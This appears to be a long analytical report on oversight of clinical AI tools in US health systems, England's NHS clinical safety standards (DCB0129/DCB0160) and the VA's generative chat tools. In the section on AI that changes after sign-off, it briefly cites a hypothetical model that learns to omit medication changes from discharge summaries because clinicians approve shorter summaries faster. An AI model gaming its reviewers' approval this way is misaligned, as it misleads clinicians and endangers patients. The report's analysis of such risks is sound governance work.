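The Academy promises that an operator gives a health system "someone accountable 24/7" and describes operators watching systems "round-the-clock". One person cannot provide that coverage. UCSF advertised its post as eight-hour day shifts from Monday to Friday, which cover less than a quarter of the week.

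Keeping one person on duty at all times would take about five employees, if each worked 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year. At UCSF's advertised pay, their salaries alone would total about $640,000 to $960,000 a year.

Few hospitals need an operator on duty around the clock. Suppose the lactate code changes at 5 p.m. on a Friday and the operator sees the warning at 9 a.m. on Monday. In those 64 hours, the hypothetical sepsis alert screens about 530 patients and misses about five more with sepsis than it usually would. An operator who works office hours would still be much better than quarterly review, as long as software has detected the fault by Monday.

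Software could also send the most urgent warnings to whoever is on call. That person needs written instructions, because an on-call technician may never have heard of the sepsis alert.

Clinicians can share the routine monitoring. In Healthcare Innovation's *How Inova Health Chose an AI Management Platform*, an Inova representative describes software that would let a primary care doctor track the tool that drafts replies to patients. Inova keeps this platform separate from its inventory because not every tool needs that level of monitoring. Joyce and colleagues similarly suggest that user feedback and occasional reviews may be enough for lower-risk tools. An operator following this advice could spend most of the week on the few tools that can do serious harm.

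Cover also matters when the operator resigns. Joyce and colleagues advise health systems to reassign accountability whenever people change jobs. One departure leaves a few gaps when each tool has a separate owner, but if a single operator leaves and the post stays empty for three months, the inventory, monitoring and vendor contracts could all lapse.

### The power to stop a tool

In April 2020, the AI committee at the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert, the Epic Sepsis Model. Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the pandemic had changed the patient population and the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was producing spurious alerts. Singh was chairing the committee by 2021 and later moved to San Diego.

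*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* adds that nurses had reported too many alerts and the hospital paused them three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Singh told Healthcare Purchasing News, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, that the wider study found daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. That is 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the patients who remained were sicker.

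The case counts against the idea that committees are always too slow. Nurses noticed the problem, the committee had the power to act, and Finlayson and colleagues mention no full-time operator. But this fault was easy to notice because every unnecessary alert interrupted somebody. The lactate fault produces fewer alerts than usual, which nurses are unlikely to complain about. An operator would be more useful for less noticeable faults like this one.

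Finlayson and colleagues would divide the work between the committee and frontline staff. Routine IT procedures should include notifying the committee of any institution-wide change to data that a model uses, and clinicians should report documentation changes that the IT department may miss. With the IT notices, the committee would probably have caught the lactate code before it caused trouble. An operator could receive both the IT notices and the clinicians' reports.

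An operator who finds a fault but cannot stop the tool has to persuade someone else to stop it, perhaps at a weekend. The Academy promotes the operator as a "single point of accountability" and urges health systems to give the post decision rights, but it doesn't specify which decisions. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* says governance works only when someone has "both the information and authority to act", and it treats the authority to restrict or stop a tool as essential in institutions of any size.

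Chairing the committee is one way to get that authority. At Community Health Network, the director of AI and data governance leads an executive steering committee that includes the chief medical officer and the chief financial officer, according to *New AMA Guidance on AI Adoption and Governance Is Essential for CMOs* (Cheney, 2025). The role combines an operator's job with access to the people who control the money. At UCI Health, Pandita leads the committee that approves tools, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that staff run a "second pass" on algorithms built into the records system. A chair may still need a meeting to make a decision, so neither arrangement guarantees that a tool can be stopped quickly.

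Hospitals could let the operator pause a tool as soon as it crosses a limit in the monitoring plan, and have the committee decide later whether to repair it or withdraw it permanently. A pause is easy to reverse, so a mistaken one usually does less harm than a mistaken withdrawal.

Even a pause can do harm. With the wrong lactate code, the hypothetical sepsis alert still fires for six of the ten patients who have sepsis each day. If the operator switches it off, all ten go without an alert instead of four. It may be safer to leave it running, warn the wards and ask nurses to check lactate themselves. At Michigan the problem was too many alerts, so the case for switching the tool off was much stronger. An operator with a background in compliance shouldn't have to make this judgement alone, which is a good reason to have the clinical owner on call.

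The choice is easier if staff have prepared for it. Joyce and colleagues recommend a substitute workflow for any tool that a hospital takes offline. For the sepsis alert, this could be a paper checklist that nurses complete every few hours.

### Legal liability stays where it was

The job title does not decide who pays when a patient is hurt. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, set out three parties who may be liable under existing principles:

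- A developer may be liable for a defective design, for inadequate testing or for failing to warn users about a tool's limits.
- A hospital may be negligent if it uses an unsuitable tool. It may also breach its duty to provide safe equipment if it fails to install necessary updates or keeps using a tool that performs poorly.
- A surgeon may be negligent for following a flawed recommendation that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong.

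Formal precedent is scarce, so courts may draw these lines differently, but the list does not include an operator as a separate party who takes on the hospital's or the surgeon's share of liability. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend a governance committee and a chief health AI officer, who would vet new models, monitor existing ones and phase out those that underperform. They argue that the post may prevent some harm, but concede that such measures "may not solve the issue of liability when there is harm".

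An operator's regular monitoring and prompt updates would also help a hospital show that it had taken care. But if the operator reported in March that a sepsis alert was failing and nobody with authority acted until June, the monitoring records might help an injured patient prove negligence. This is another reason to give whoever monitors a tool the power to stop it.

The operator's work on contracts may have more effect on who pays for an injury. Hashimoto and colleagues note that companies supplying AI to hospitals may use disclaimers and indemnity clauses to allocate risk. An operator might save the hospital more money by finding such a clause before the contract is signed than by finding it after an injury.

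### The drawbacks, and one that the Academy leaves out

The Academy acknowledges four drawbacks. The role adds to the payroll when margins are tight. Without clear decision rights, it can turn into "governance theater". An operator who acts as a gatekeeper may slow innovation. Few candidates combine clinical fluency, judgement about risk and technical knowledge.

The salary may be the smaller part of the cost. UCSF's advertised pay is close to the roughly $152,000 a year that UW Health would spend on technical support for its opioid screener. A good operator will also find more work for other people, such as retraining models and testing updates. DHInsights reports that one health system's early radiology triage tools brought permanent training, governance and compliance costs that were missing from the business case. UCLA Health's IT workforce has grown from under 300 before 2013 to more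 than 1,000, and payments for care have not risen to match. AI accounts for only part of that growth, but a new operator would need more time from a department already under pressure.

Gatekeeping can also leave the inventory incomplete, because staff are more likely to tell an operator about dangerous uses if the operator can approve harmless ones in a day.

In *Do health care organizations need a chief AI officer?* (Robeznieks, 2024), Brett Oliver, chief medical information officer of Baptist Health Medical Group in Kentucky, recalls that an entire conference panel answered no to that question. Oliver raises a problem missing from the Academy's list, which is that everyone else may assume the person with the title is taking care of AI. Oliver imagines a vendor telling the staff who run a radiotherapy machine that an AI upgrade will arrive in two weeks and that they needn't do anything.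 The AI officer may never hear of the call, so those staff must know enough to ask whether anyone has evaluated the upgrade.

Baptist Health instead set up an oversight committee and a central office, the AI Enablement Center, with representatives from the departments. The office holds the policies and handles proposals, so some of an operator's work gets done without one person doing it all. Oliver added that the panel did not mean to criticise health systems that had chosen differently.

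When VCU Health in Virginia was looking for a chief data and AI officer, its chief information officer, Ellen Wiegand, argued by contrast that AI strategy needs dedicated time and cannot be an "other duty as assigned" for existing leaders. Both arguments are plausible, and they are compatible if the dedicated person trains staff to ask Oliver's question.

### The American Medical Association's three tiers

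The AMA recommends spreading the work. *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) describes a three-tier model. Clinical executives set priorities and delegate responsibilities. Advisory councils review technologies, deal with clinical concerns and check that new tools work with existing systems. Frontline staff in the specialties help develop and deploy tools that suit their own patients. The AMA lists eight executives who often take part, including the chief medical officer and the general counsel but not a chief AI officer.

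The AMA would have a team monitor the tool after launch. Henry (2025), in *Your organization has rolled out the health AI tool. What’s next?*, says the team needs at least a clinical champion, a data scientist or statistician who knows the tool, and an administrative leader. They plan the measurements, audit the output, collect users' feedback and report concerns to the developer. Together they have most of the skills that the Academy finds hard to hire in one person.

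The AMA's model is better than the Academy's at bringing in clinical knowledge, but it is weaker on coordination. Forty tools would mean 120 places on three-member monitoring teams, although one data scientist could fill many of them. Someone would have to check that every team kept meeting. It is also unclear which of the three members could switch a tool off. Justice lists who will be accountable for oversight and compliance among the questions that each organisation must answer for itself.

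Splitting responsibility among executives can create similar gaps. Cheney reports that at Providence, a large health system, the chief data officer leads a workgroup on AI guardrails, the chief information security officer leads a committee on information protection, and the chief ethicist leads a council on data ethics. Each group has a clear subject, but a laboratory code that weakens a sepsis alert doesn't obviously fall under information protection or data ethics, and it may not reach the AI workgroup until someone recognises it as an AI problem.

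A hospital could use an operator to fill these gaps while keeping the AMA's teams. The operator would maintain the inventory, chase late monitoring reports and pass warnings to the right team, and the clinical champion would make the judgements about patients. CHAI's *AI Governance Playbook* (2026) allows for this, since it asks organisations to identify a policy owner who may be a chief AI officer "or equivalent". In a small hospital, a quality manager might coordinate this work for a day or two a week, with written authority to pause a tool after calling its clinical owner.

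## Clinical safety officers in England's NHS

Two national standards give organisations in England's publicly funded National Health Service (NHS) the same basic oversight arrangement, whereas the American health systems each designed their own. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy and use it. Both call for a clinical safety officer, a clinician who oversees the assessment of risks to patients.

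According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018. NHS England, the national body that oversees the health service, wrote them for digital technology in general, so an electronic records system needs the same kinds of safety document as a sepsis alert.

The official entry for DCB0160, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), states that the standard now includes medical devices. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that this holds only for device software that forms part of a health IT system, such as a drug interaction checker inside a prescribing system. The standards do not apply to software embedded in an X-ray machine or to standalone device software. A sepsis alert in the records system is covered, but an AI product that radiologists run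 separately may not be.

That boundary affects what a hospital can find out. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must give the hospital its safety case report. A device manufacturer that follows only the international standard, ISO 14971, must disclose the remaining risks but does not have to share the rest of its analysis.

### The officer and the documents

A clinical safety officer must be a registered health or care professional with training in digital safety. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists tasks the officer may do, including running hazard workshops, judging whether the evidence shows that risks are under control, and writing or reviewing the main documents. The officer also gives clinical sign-off before staff start to use the technology.

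The hazard log records what could go wrong, how badly it could harm a patient and what people will do to prevent it. The clinical safety case is the argument, with evidence, that the technology is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* traces safety cases to the nuclear industry and contrasts them with compliance-based approaches, in which a product counts as safe if it meets technical standards. A safety case must instead show that someone has understood the relevant risks and dealt with them.

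A manufacturer needs one DCB0129 safety case for each product and can reuse it for every customer. Each organisation that deploys the product needs its own DCB0160 assessment, because wards, staff and connected systems differ.

### The sepsis alert before and after launch

Suppose an NHS trust, which runs hospitals or other health services, buys the invented sepsis alert. The supplier's safety officer has recorded that the software substitutes a typical value when it finds no lactate result. The supplier can't stop a hospital from changing its laboratory codes, so it passes responsibility for that risk to the trust and says so in its safety case report.

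The trust's own officer reads the report and holds a workshop with nurses, IT staff and the laboratory manager. Part of the resulting hazard log might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible harm | Control | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory changes the lactate code | The alert misses patients with sepsis | Test the alert before any code change | Laboratory manager and IT staff |
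| The alert reaches a phone that nobody is carrying | Late antibiotics | Name a phone holder for every shift | Ward manager |
| Too many false alerts | Nurses ignore a correct one | Review the alert rate each month | Clinical owner |

The officer combines the log with the results of local validation in the safety case. The trust must then record what remaining risk it will accept on behalf of its patients. The standards make "top management" accountable overall, so the board remains responsible even after the officer signs.

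This process could well prevent the lactate fault. If the laboratory manager remembers the workshop when the new analyser arrives months later, IT staff can link the new code to the alert before anyone switches over. The officer can then update the log.

The control could also fail through ordinary staff turnover if the laboratory manager leaves and the successor has never seen the log. When the code changes, the document would still describe the correct control, but nobody would carry it out. DCB0160 covers risks at launch, during use and after updates, so the officer has grounds to keep checking but may not have the time.

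If a nurse then reports late treatment, the report may reach Learning from Patient Safety Events, the national recording service. NHS England's *Progress against digital clinical safety strategic commitments* describes three new digital safety fields for certain types of incident. Digital safety experts now formally review every incident that indicates severe harm or death, and can issue national alerts. This gives England a way to spot the same fault at several trusts, which no single American health system has. As at Duke, though, a report that doesn't mention software may not be recognised as a digital incident.

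### What "have regard to" means

Bodies with health and care functions must currently "have regard to" the standards. In English public law, this generally means that they must consider the standards properly and may depart from them only with good reason.

Two changes allow stricter duties in future versions:

- Since 7 July 2025, section 95 of the Health and Care Act 2022 has replaced "have regard to" with "must comply" in the law on information standards.
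- Since 5 February 2026, section 121 of the Data Use and Access Act 2025 has allowed that duty to extend to IT providers.

NHS England states that the older duty still applies to the current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160, and that future revisions are likely to use the new powers. The UK government's *Information standards for health and adult social care in England* proposed a procedure for such revisions, under which ministers or NHS England would have to take advice before preparing a standard.

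People often describe the standards as more binding than they are. NHS England calls them "mandatory" in its own consultation, and researchers who studied compliance call them legal requirements. The difference mainly helps trusts that can show why they departed from a standard, and many trusts appear never to have considered the standards.

### How many technologies have safety documents

No national body routinely monitors compliance, so for *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 organisations in February and March 2025. Public bodies must release the information requested unless an exemption applies. Most of the organisations were trusts, and 42 were integrated care boards, which plan and pay for care in an area. The researchers asked each organisation how many digital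 health technologies it used, and how many of them had both safety case reports, only one or neither.

The original paper reports 204 replies, of which 178 gave a number of technologies, for a total of 14,747. A follow-up by the same team in August 2026 reports 211 replies and 14,848 technologies, perhaps because it includes late replies. Both report that about 70% of technologies had no documented assurance under either standard, 17% had it under both, and the rest had it under only one.

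These figures count deployments, so a product used at fifty trusts is counted fifty times, and the 14,848 deployments involve a smaller number of different products. Counting this way is sensible because each trust needs its own assessment.

The percentages come from smaller groups of organisations that could answer the detailed questions. The 70% figure is based on 8,536 technologies, of which 5,982 had no documents. The researchers reached their headline figure of more than 10,000 unassured technologies by assuming the same rate where organisations gave no details. The true number could easily be higher, since an organisation that can't say which of its tools have safety documents probably has such documents for only a few of them.

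"No documented assurance" also covers several situations. One organisation explained that it did not request the supplier's report when buying software and did not record it, though suppliers "should provide this by default". Some of its products may have good DCB0129 safety cases that nobody at the organisation has read, while others may never have had one. Oskrochi and colleagues treat the missing documents as evidence that no risk assessment took place, which is a stronger conclusion than the replies support. The practical result for the hospital is similar, though, because staff can't act on a warning about lactate codes that stays in the supplier's files.

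The 17% is the share with the right documents, so it may also overstate the share with good ones. The researchers did not assess the quality of the safety cases, and they know of some that were barely altered templates or copies from other organisations.

### Larger portfolios look worse

At the median organisation, 26% of technologies were fully assured, but across all organisations combined the figure was only 17%. The combined figure is lower because organisations with more technologies tended to have a smaller share assured.

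One explanation is that the safety work falls behind as a trust's portfolio of technologies grows. No fully compliant trust had more than 50 technologies, while one trust reported 1,115.

But part of the pattern may come from how organisations counted. Three trusts reported only three technologies each, which is implausible for a whole hospital group, and one respondent thought the standards applied only to its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). A trust that counts five well-documented systems and ignores a hundred small ones will appear to have few technologies and high compliance. Oskrochi and colleagues reasonably conclude that the true number of technologies is higher than reported.

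Neither standard appears to have produced a reliable list of what is in use. Some organisations refused to answer because finding the information would take too long, or because they had "no central register for clinical systems". A rule like Duke's, which requires staff to register every clinical algorithm, would at least have let them answer the first question.

Some of the gap is "legacy debt", software that predates the standards or that trusts installed before they took the standards seriously. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. The researchers disagree. Their best example, which resembles the lactate fault, is QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a person's risk of heart disease and stroke. In one supplier's records system, errors in matching clinical codes gave some patients the wrong score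 from 2009 until 2016, while the calculator appeared to be working. Between 260,000 and 270,000 people were affected.

Three of the four researchers declared interests in digital health companies or consultancies, and two of them are involved in selling clinical safety services, so they would gain from stricter enforcement. But the figures came from the NHS organisations, which had an incentive to present their compliance favourably. Ben Jeeves, who chairs the safety officers' council, found the results "alarming" but not surprising, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

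### One full-time post, often in pieces

The follow-up, *Unfit for the future?* by Roy-Highley and colleagues, used unpublished answers about safety officers' hours and comments organisations had added to their replies. BMJ Group, which published the paper, reports that organisations had an average of about one full-time equivalent officer, with 1.3 in trusts and 0.4 in integrated care boards. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* gives the overall mean as 1.1 and the median as 1.0.

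A full-time equivalent figure does not show how the work is divided. A trust with one equivalent post may have five clinicians who each spend a day a week on safety. The comments suggested that even these figures were too high, because officers usually did the work alongside other duties. Another 22 organisations could not say how much time they spent on the standards. At 11, a senior leader such as the chief nurse or an associate medical director held the role. A chief nurse can get a faulty alert switched off faster than most people, but is unlikely to spend long reading a hazard log.

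NHS England says that thousands of safety officers have trained and taken up roles at manufacturers and care organisations. If all 211 organisations had the average of 1.1 full-time equivalent safety officers, the total would be only about 230 full-time posts. England seems to have far more people qualified for the role than people with enough time to do it.

Oskrochi and colleagues say that officers typically qualify after nine to twelve hours of instruction, much of it online. They argue that good officers also need technical understanding, clinical experience and the confidence to challenge senior managers during a purchase. Twelve hours may be enough to learn the documents, but it is not enough to learn how to question a supplier's validation study.

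Roy-Highley and colleagues found four causes of non-compliance, which they think reinforce each other:

- Staff did not understand the standards well.
- Governance and oversight were immature.
- The processes for assurance did not work.
- Organisations treated the safety officer's job as an addition to another role.

An organisation that doesn't know which technologies need assessment tends to assess a system only after something has gone wrong. One respondent in the original study said this about its older systems.

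The evidence for these causes is thinner than the evidence for low compliance. It comes from short comments in freedom-of-information replies, and the researchers could not ask follow-up questions. The person who replied may not have been the safety officer. The study also left out general practices and adult social care, where the standards apply but specialist help may be scarcer. A 2024 survey of safety officers does suggest similar causes. *Digital clinical safety in the UK*, a sponsored article in Digital Health, reports that the officers complained of too little capacity, poor understanding of their role and weak support from senior leaders.

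### About 64 technologies for each post

Dividing 14,848 technologies by 211 organisations gives about 70 each. With 1.1 posts per organisation, that is some 64 technologies for each full-time post.

If a full-time officer works 37.5 hours a week for 46 weeks, each technology gets about 27 hours a year. That time has to cover the initial assessment of new products, vendor updates, incidents, meetings and the backlog of older systems. It might be plenty for a stable appointment-booking system but far too little for an electronic patient record.

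The ratio is very rough. It covers all digital technology, not only AI, and some of the 211 organisations gave no count of technologies or no figure for officers' hours. Using only the organisations that counted their technologies raises the average number of technologies from 70 to 83, or about 75 per post. The ratio also differed by type of organisation, with roughly 80 technologies per post in trusts and about 20 in integrated care boards.

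The figure does not show how many technologies one officer can safely oversee. Nobody has compared faults or harm at trusts with different ratios. But the Health Management Academy's proposed governance operator would monitor AI tools full-time, while a full-time safety officer in England must also oversee other technologies.

### AI that changes after sign-off

The standards are particularly hard to apply to AI. In *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, Khozam (2025), a pharmacist who leads on electronic prescribing at West London NHS Trust, argues that they suit software with fixed logic. Khozam identifies three assumptions behind them: that a system behaves consistently, that testing reveals all its risks, and that it works in use as it did in testing. A dose calculator comes close to meeting all three, but a language model that writes discharge summaries may meet none.

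Khozam imagines such a model learning that clinicians approve summaries faster if it leaves out certain details, and so starting to omit medication changes. That would require a tool that learns from how staff review its work. Khozam also describes a more ordinary cause of the same harm, a background upgrade that alters the summaries without anyone at the hospital noticing.

The standards already require manufacturers to keep managing risks after they change a product, and the deploying organisation to assess the risks of an update. This works if a supplier releases a new version twice a year, but works badly if it changes the model every few weeks. NHS England acknowledges that software development has moved towards short, continuous cycles. With 64 technologies per post, even two updates a year for each would mean 128 assessments, or nearly three a working week.

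Drift is harder still, because it may involve no update to the tool. The laboratory's system is also health software, so changing the lactate code should prompt an assessment, but the officer would have to know that a ward alert depends on that code. Concept drift after a new treatment guideline may involve no technical change, so nothing would trigger a review.

A safety case could address some of this if its argument depended on continuing evidence. The trust could accept the sepsis alert on condition that it stays within the limits set in a monitoring plan like Stanford's. If the alert crossed a limit, the safety case would no longer hold and someone would have to reopen it. The trust would also need staff to take the measurements.

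The same shortage would limit Khozam's proposals, which include logging every letter and summary, looking for changes in meaning over time, and having a designated clinical or digital lead review a daily report on each system's output. Ten minutes a day on one tool takes about 61 hours a year, more than twice the average time available per technology, so hospitals could do this only for the riskiest tools.

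Khozam also wants suppliers to try to make their tools fail, for example by omitting new medicines, and to include the results in the safety case. This would require less of hospitals and should be easier to adopt.

Some trusts have deployed AI without meeting even the existing standards. Khozam reports that NHS England warned about non-compliant AI transcription tools and that the national chief clinical information officer ordered trusts to stop using non-compliant AI tools. The order shows that a national body can act quickly across many hospitals, but it also suggests that local sign-off had not kept those tools out.

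### The focus groups and the 2026 consultation

NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 with safety officers, manufacturers, care providers and other experts. All of them wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and they concluded that no existing standard could replace the current pair. They also wanted:

- requirements that vary with risk, as they do for medical devices;
- coverage of AI governance and of interactions between complex systems;
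- stronger monitoring after implementation, and guidance on resources;
- better tracking of compliance and clearer consequences for organisations that fall short.

People who work with the standards were unlikely to recommend abolishing them. Manufacturers also supported compulsory rules, which is more telling because they bear part of the cost.

NHS England then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Its 41 questions covered risk tiers, the treatment of legacy systems, whether the safety officer's role needs a clearer definition, and whether people who are not registered professionals should be able to hold it. Respondents could also choose what officers need most from a list that included protected time.

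Despite the focus groups' concerns about AI, NHS England put its question on AI in the optional part about implementation guidance, and asked only whether that guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology. It expects changes to the standards themselves to come mainly from answers to the earlier part, where respondents could propose an AI requirement under a general question about what was missing. Otherwise, AI may be covered only in guidance, even if the revised standards carry the stricter duty to comply.

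Protected time is also in the optional part. Flashman (2026), chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, gives it more weight in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, calling for safety officers to have time, authority and protection. Flashman argues that the standards are the right instrument but have become paperwork that organisations complete to satisfy procurement, and also calls for patients to have a place in the process and for digital incident data to feed into national learning.

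Clinical safety officers already have to sign off a technology before launch, so it is easy to overlook whether they also have the authority to switch off a tool that a ward has used for a year. Oskrochi and colleagues compare the role to that of a data protection officer, who must stay independent of the managers whose plans they examine. That may be difficult for a clinical safety officer whose other job depends on the same managers.

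NHS England has promised a report on the responses and its proposed approach. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so the 2018 versions remain in force. It may also have to take account of the separate recommendations in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which the MHRA, the medical devices regulator, published the day before the consultation closed. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44 of them.

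### Central assessment with local risk management

Roy-Highley and colleagues want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers in England, to enforce the standards. They would also add compliance to the national framework for judging NHS organisations and create a career path for safety officers, with tiers based on competence. Enforcement alone could make matters worse if trusts responded by producing documents faster. For example, an officer with 27 hours per technology might copy another trust's safety case to meet an inspector's deadline.

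The proposal to combine central assessment with local risk management would reduce the amount of work. If a hundred trusts buy the same sepsis alert, each should carry out a full DCB0160 assessment. Much of this is repetition, since the software fills in missing lactate values the same way everywhere. A central team could examine that hazard once and tell every trust what it found. Each trust would then manage the risks that depend on its own laboratory codes, phones and staffing.

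Suppose, for illustration, that a full assessment takes 40 hours, 25 of which go on questions with the same answer at every trust. A hundred trusts working separately would spend 4,000 hours, but if those shared questions were answered once centrally and each trust did only the remaining 15 hours, the total would fall to 1,525. The saving would be greatest for widely used products and small for a tool that only two trusts have bought.

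The original study had already called for a central, preferably public, database of manufacturers' safety case reports, and for ways to share local assessments and warn other officers about incidents. If one trust discovered the lactate fault, the others could check their own codes the next day. Even a simple shared list would help officers, who currently each have to request the same report from the same supplier.

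If the work is centralised, a hazard that the central team misses could also go unexamined at a hundred trusts, whereas separate officers might have found it at one or two. A busy trust may also treat national approval as permission to go live, even though the central team could not assess the risks from that trust's own laboratory and wards. The trust would still need an officer with enough time to ask the laboratory what is about to change.

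## AI chat tools and incident reporting at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans, gave its staff two general-purpose AI chat tools: VA GPT, which it built itself, and Copilot Chat, which Microsoft supplies. Staff may enter patients' health information into both. VA introduced the tools without any check on clinical use comparable to the one in England's safety standards, which call for a clinician to sign off health software before staff start to use it.

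The department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reviewed how the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs VA's hospitals and clinics, was using these tools. In January, the OIG warned of a potential risk to patients in a short memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It published its full findings in June, in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

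### From prompt to patient record

A clinician pastes patient information, such as old notes or a visit transcript, into the chat tool and adds a prompt, an instruction such as "summarise this hospital stay". The clinician can then copy the tool's answer into the patient's record or use it when deciding on treatment.

VA's AI teams offered training and tips on writing prompts, but nobody tested the prompts or their output centrally. One of VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

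VA OIG illustrates the risks with a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025) of AI-written clinical notes, which found a hallucination rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5%. Of these errors, 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Major hallucinations and major omissions were therefore about equally common, at roughly 0.7% and 0.6%. These figures do not apply directly to VA, whose staff use different tools and write their own prompts.

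### Two AI teams and a separate safety centre

Two small teams coordinated VA's work on AI in health care in 2025. The National AI Institute, with three staff, was part of VHA's Digital Health Office, and the chief AI officer's team was part of VA's IT department. The January memorandum describes an "informal collaboration" between their leaders, and the June report confirms that the teams had no formal governance relationship.

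Neither team coordinated with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety when introducing the chat tools for clinical use, although VHA policy makes the centre partly responsible for overseeing patient safety programmes. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors about one meeting with the Digital Health Office and some attempts at further contact, but these did not lead to a joint working group.

VHA's programme offices and field staff could also develop or acquire AI. They could consult the two teams but did not need formal approval, although they did need security clearance. In GovCIO's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*, Charles Worthington, then chief AI officer, says that an AI system needs the same authorisation as any other system before it can receive veterans' data. That check protects privacy, but it would not reveal that a tool leaves allergies out of its summaries.

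VA's AI strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), calls the department's governance "nascent but growing". VA planned to have local sites register their AI pilots centrally and report the results, and to set up regional groups to manage high-impact uses of AI in health care.

In September 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told a House subcommittee that VA had not yet carried out a recommendation to update its central AI inventory. VA released a new inventory with 367 entries in January 2026. According to MeriTalk, 138 were in use, 21 were pilots, 136 were still in development or acquisition, and VA had retired 72, although *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes them all as operating.

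### What the inspectors could measure

The inspectors worked from October 2025 to early February 2026, with a break of more than three weeks during a government shutdown. They interviewed leaders in VHA and the IT department and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes. They do not report interviewing frontline clinicians or comparing AI-written notes with the facts of a case. The review is therefore good evidence of how VA organised its oversight, but it provides little evidence of how well the tools performed.

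The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, then checked the output against the originals. VA had no similar process for the prompts its clinicians used.

VA OIG found that there was no way to measure how widely staff used the chat tools in clinical care. As a sign of the tools' popularity, the inspectors looked at 90 days of activity on two Microsoft Teams channels about AI. The chief AI officer's channel had 10,997 active users and the National AI Institute's had 4,835. Some people are counted in both figures, not all users were necessarily clinicians, and many may only have been curious. The larger channel had 1,303 posts and replies, so at least 88% of its active users wrote nothing there.

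The prompts that staff shared with each other are better evidence of clinical use. Two VHA employees had built an app that let colleagues exchange prompts for VA GPT and Copilot Chat. The app held 135 prompts, and the inspectors classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes.

These prompts show that some staff wanted to use the tools for patients' records, but they do not show that 59% of all use was clinical. Staff chose which prompts to share, and colleagues may have used some of them often and others never. FedScoop's headline, *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*, overstates the evidence, because the inspectors did not measure how many clinicians used the tools or how quickly they adopted them.

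The prompts also show why general-purpose tools are awkward to register. VA's inventory describes VA GPT as help with administrative tasks, but a prompt for discharge summaries turns it into a clinical tool, and staff can write a new prompt in minutes. VA OIG suggests that organised testing and refinement of prompts could reduce errors. If a clinician tried each of the 79 clinical prompts on 20 cases and spent ten minutes checking each result, the work would take about 260 hours, which is manageable for a health system of VA's size. This testing would not cover prompts that staff keep to themselves.

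### The federal "high-impact" category

VA must follow White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rules on how federal agencies use AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety, including human health. This applies even if a human oversees the decision. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for diagnosing patients, assessing their risks or treating them. An official who thinks such a use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

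For high-impact AI, an agency must:

1. test it before deployment;
2. complete an impact assessment;
3. monitor its performance and possible harms;
4. train the people who use it;
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. offer human review and appeals to people affected by its decisions, where appropriate;
7. seek feedback from users and the public.

The impact assessment matters most for accountability because someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review it, and a named individual must sign to accept the risk. VA did not classify the chat tools as high-impact, so these rules did not require anyone to sign to accept the risk of their clinical use.

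If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop it safely. However, the chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, and can certify small, short pilots as exempt. The deadline for agencies to document that they followed the practices was 3 April 2026, two months after the inspectors finished collecting evidence, so the inspectors were criticising VA's classification of the chat tools, not a missed deadline.

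### Two ways to write the same note

VA classified its dedicated note-writing tool, the Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact. GovCIO's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise* reported in June 2026 that about 4,000 VA staff were using it in a pilot. VA GPT had more than 95,000 users, though many do not treat patients.

| | VA GPT and Copilot Chat | Ambient AI Scribe |
|---|---|---|
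| Main purpose | General office work | Notes of patient visits |
| What the tool works from | Text and a prompt from the user | The conversation in the room |
| Common clinical output | Draft notes and summaries | Draft notes |
| Classified as high-impact | No | Yes |
| Federal minimum practices | Not required | VA applies them |

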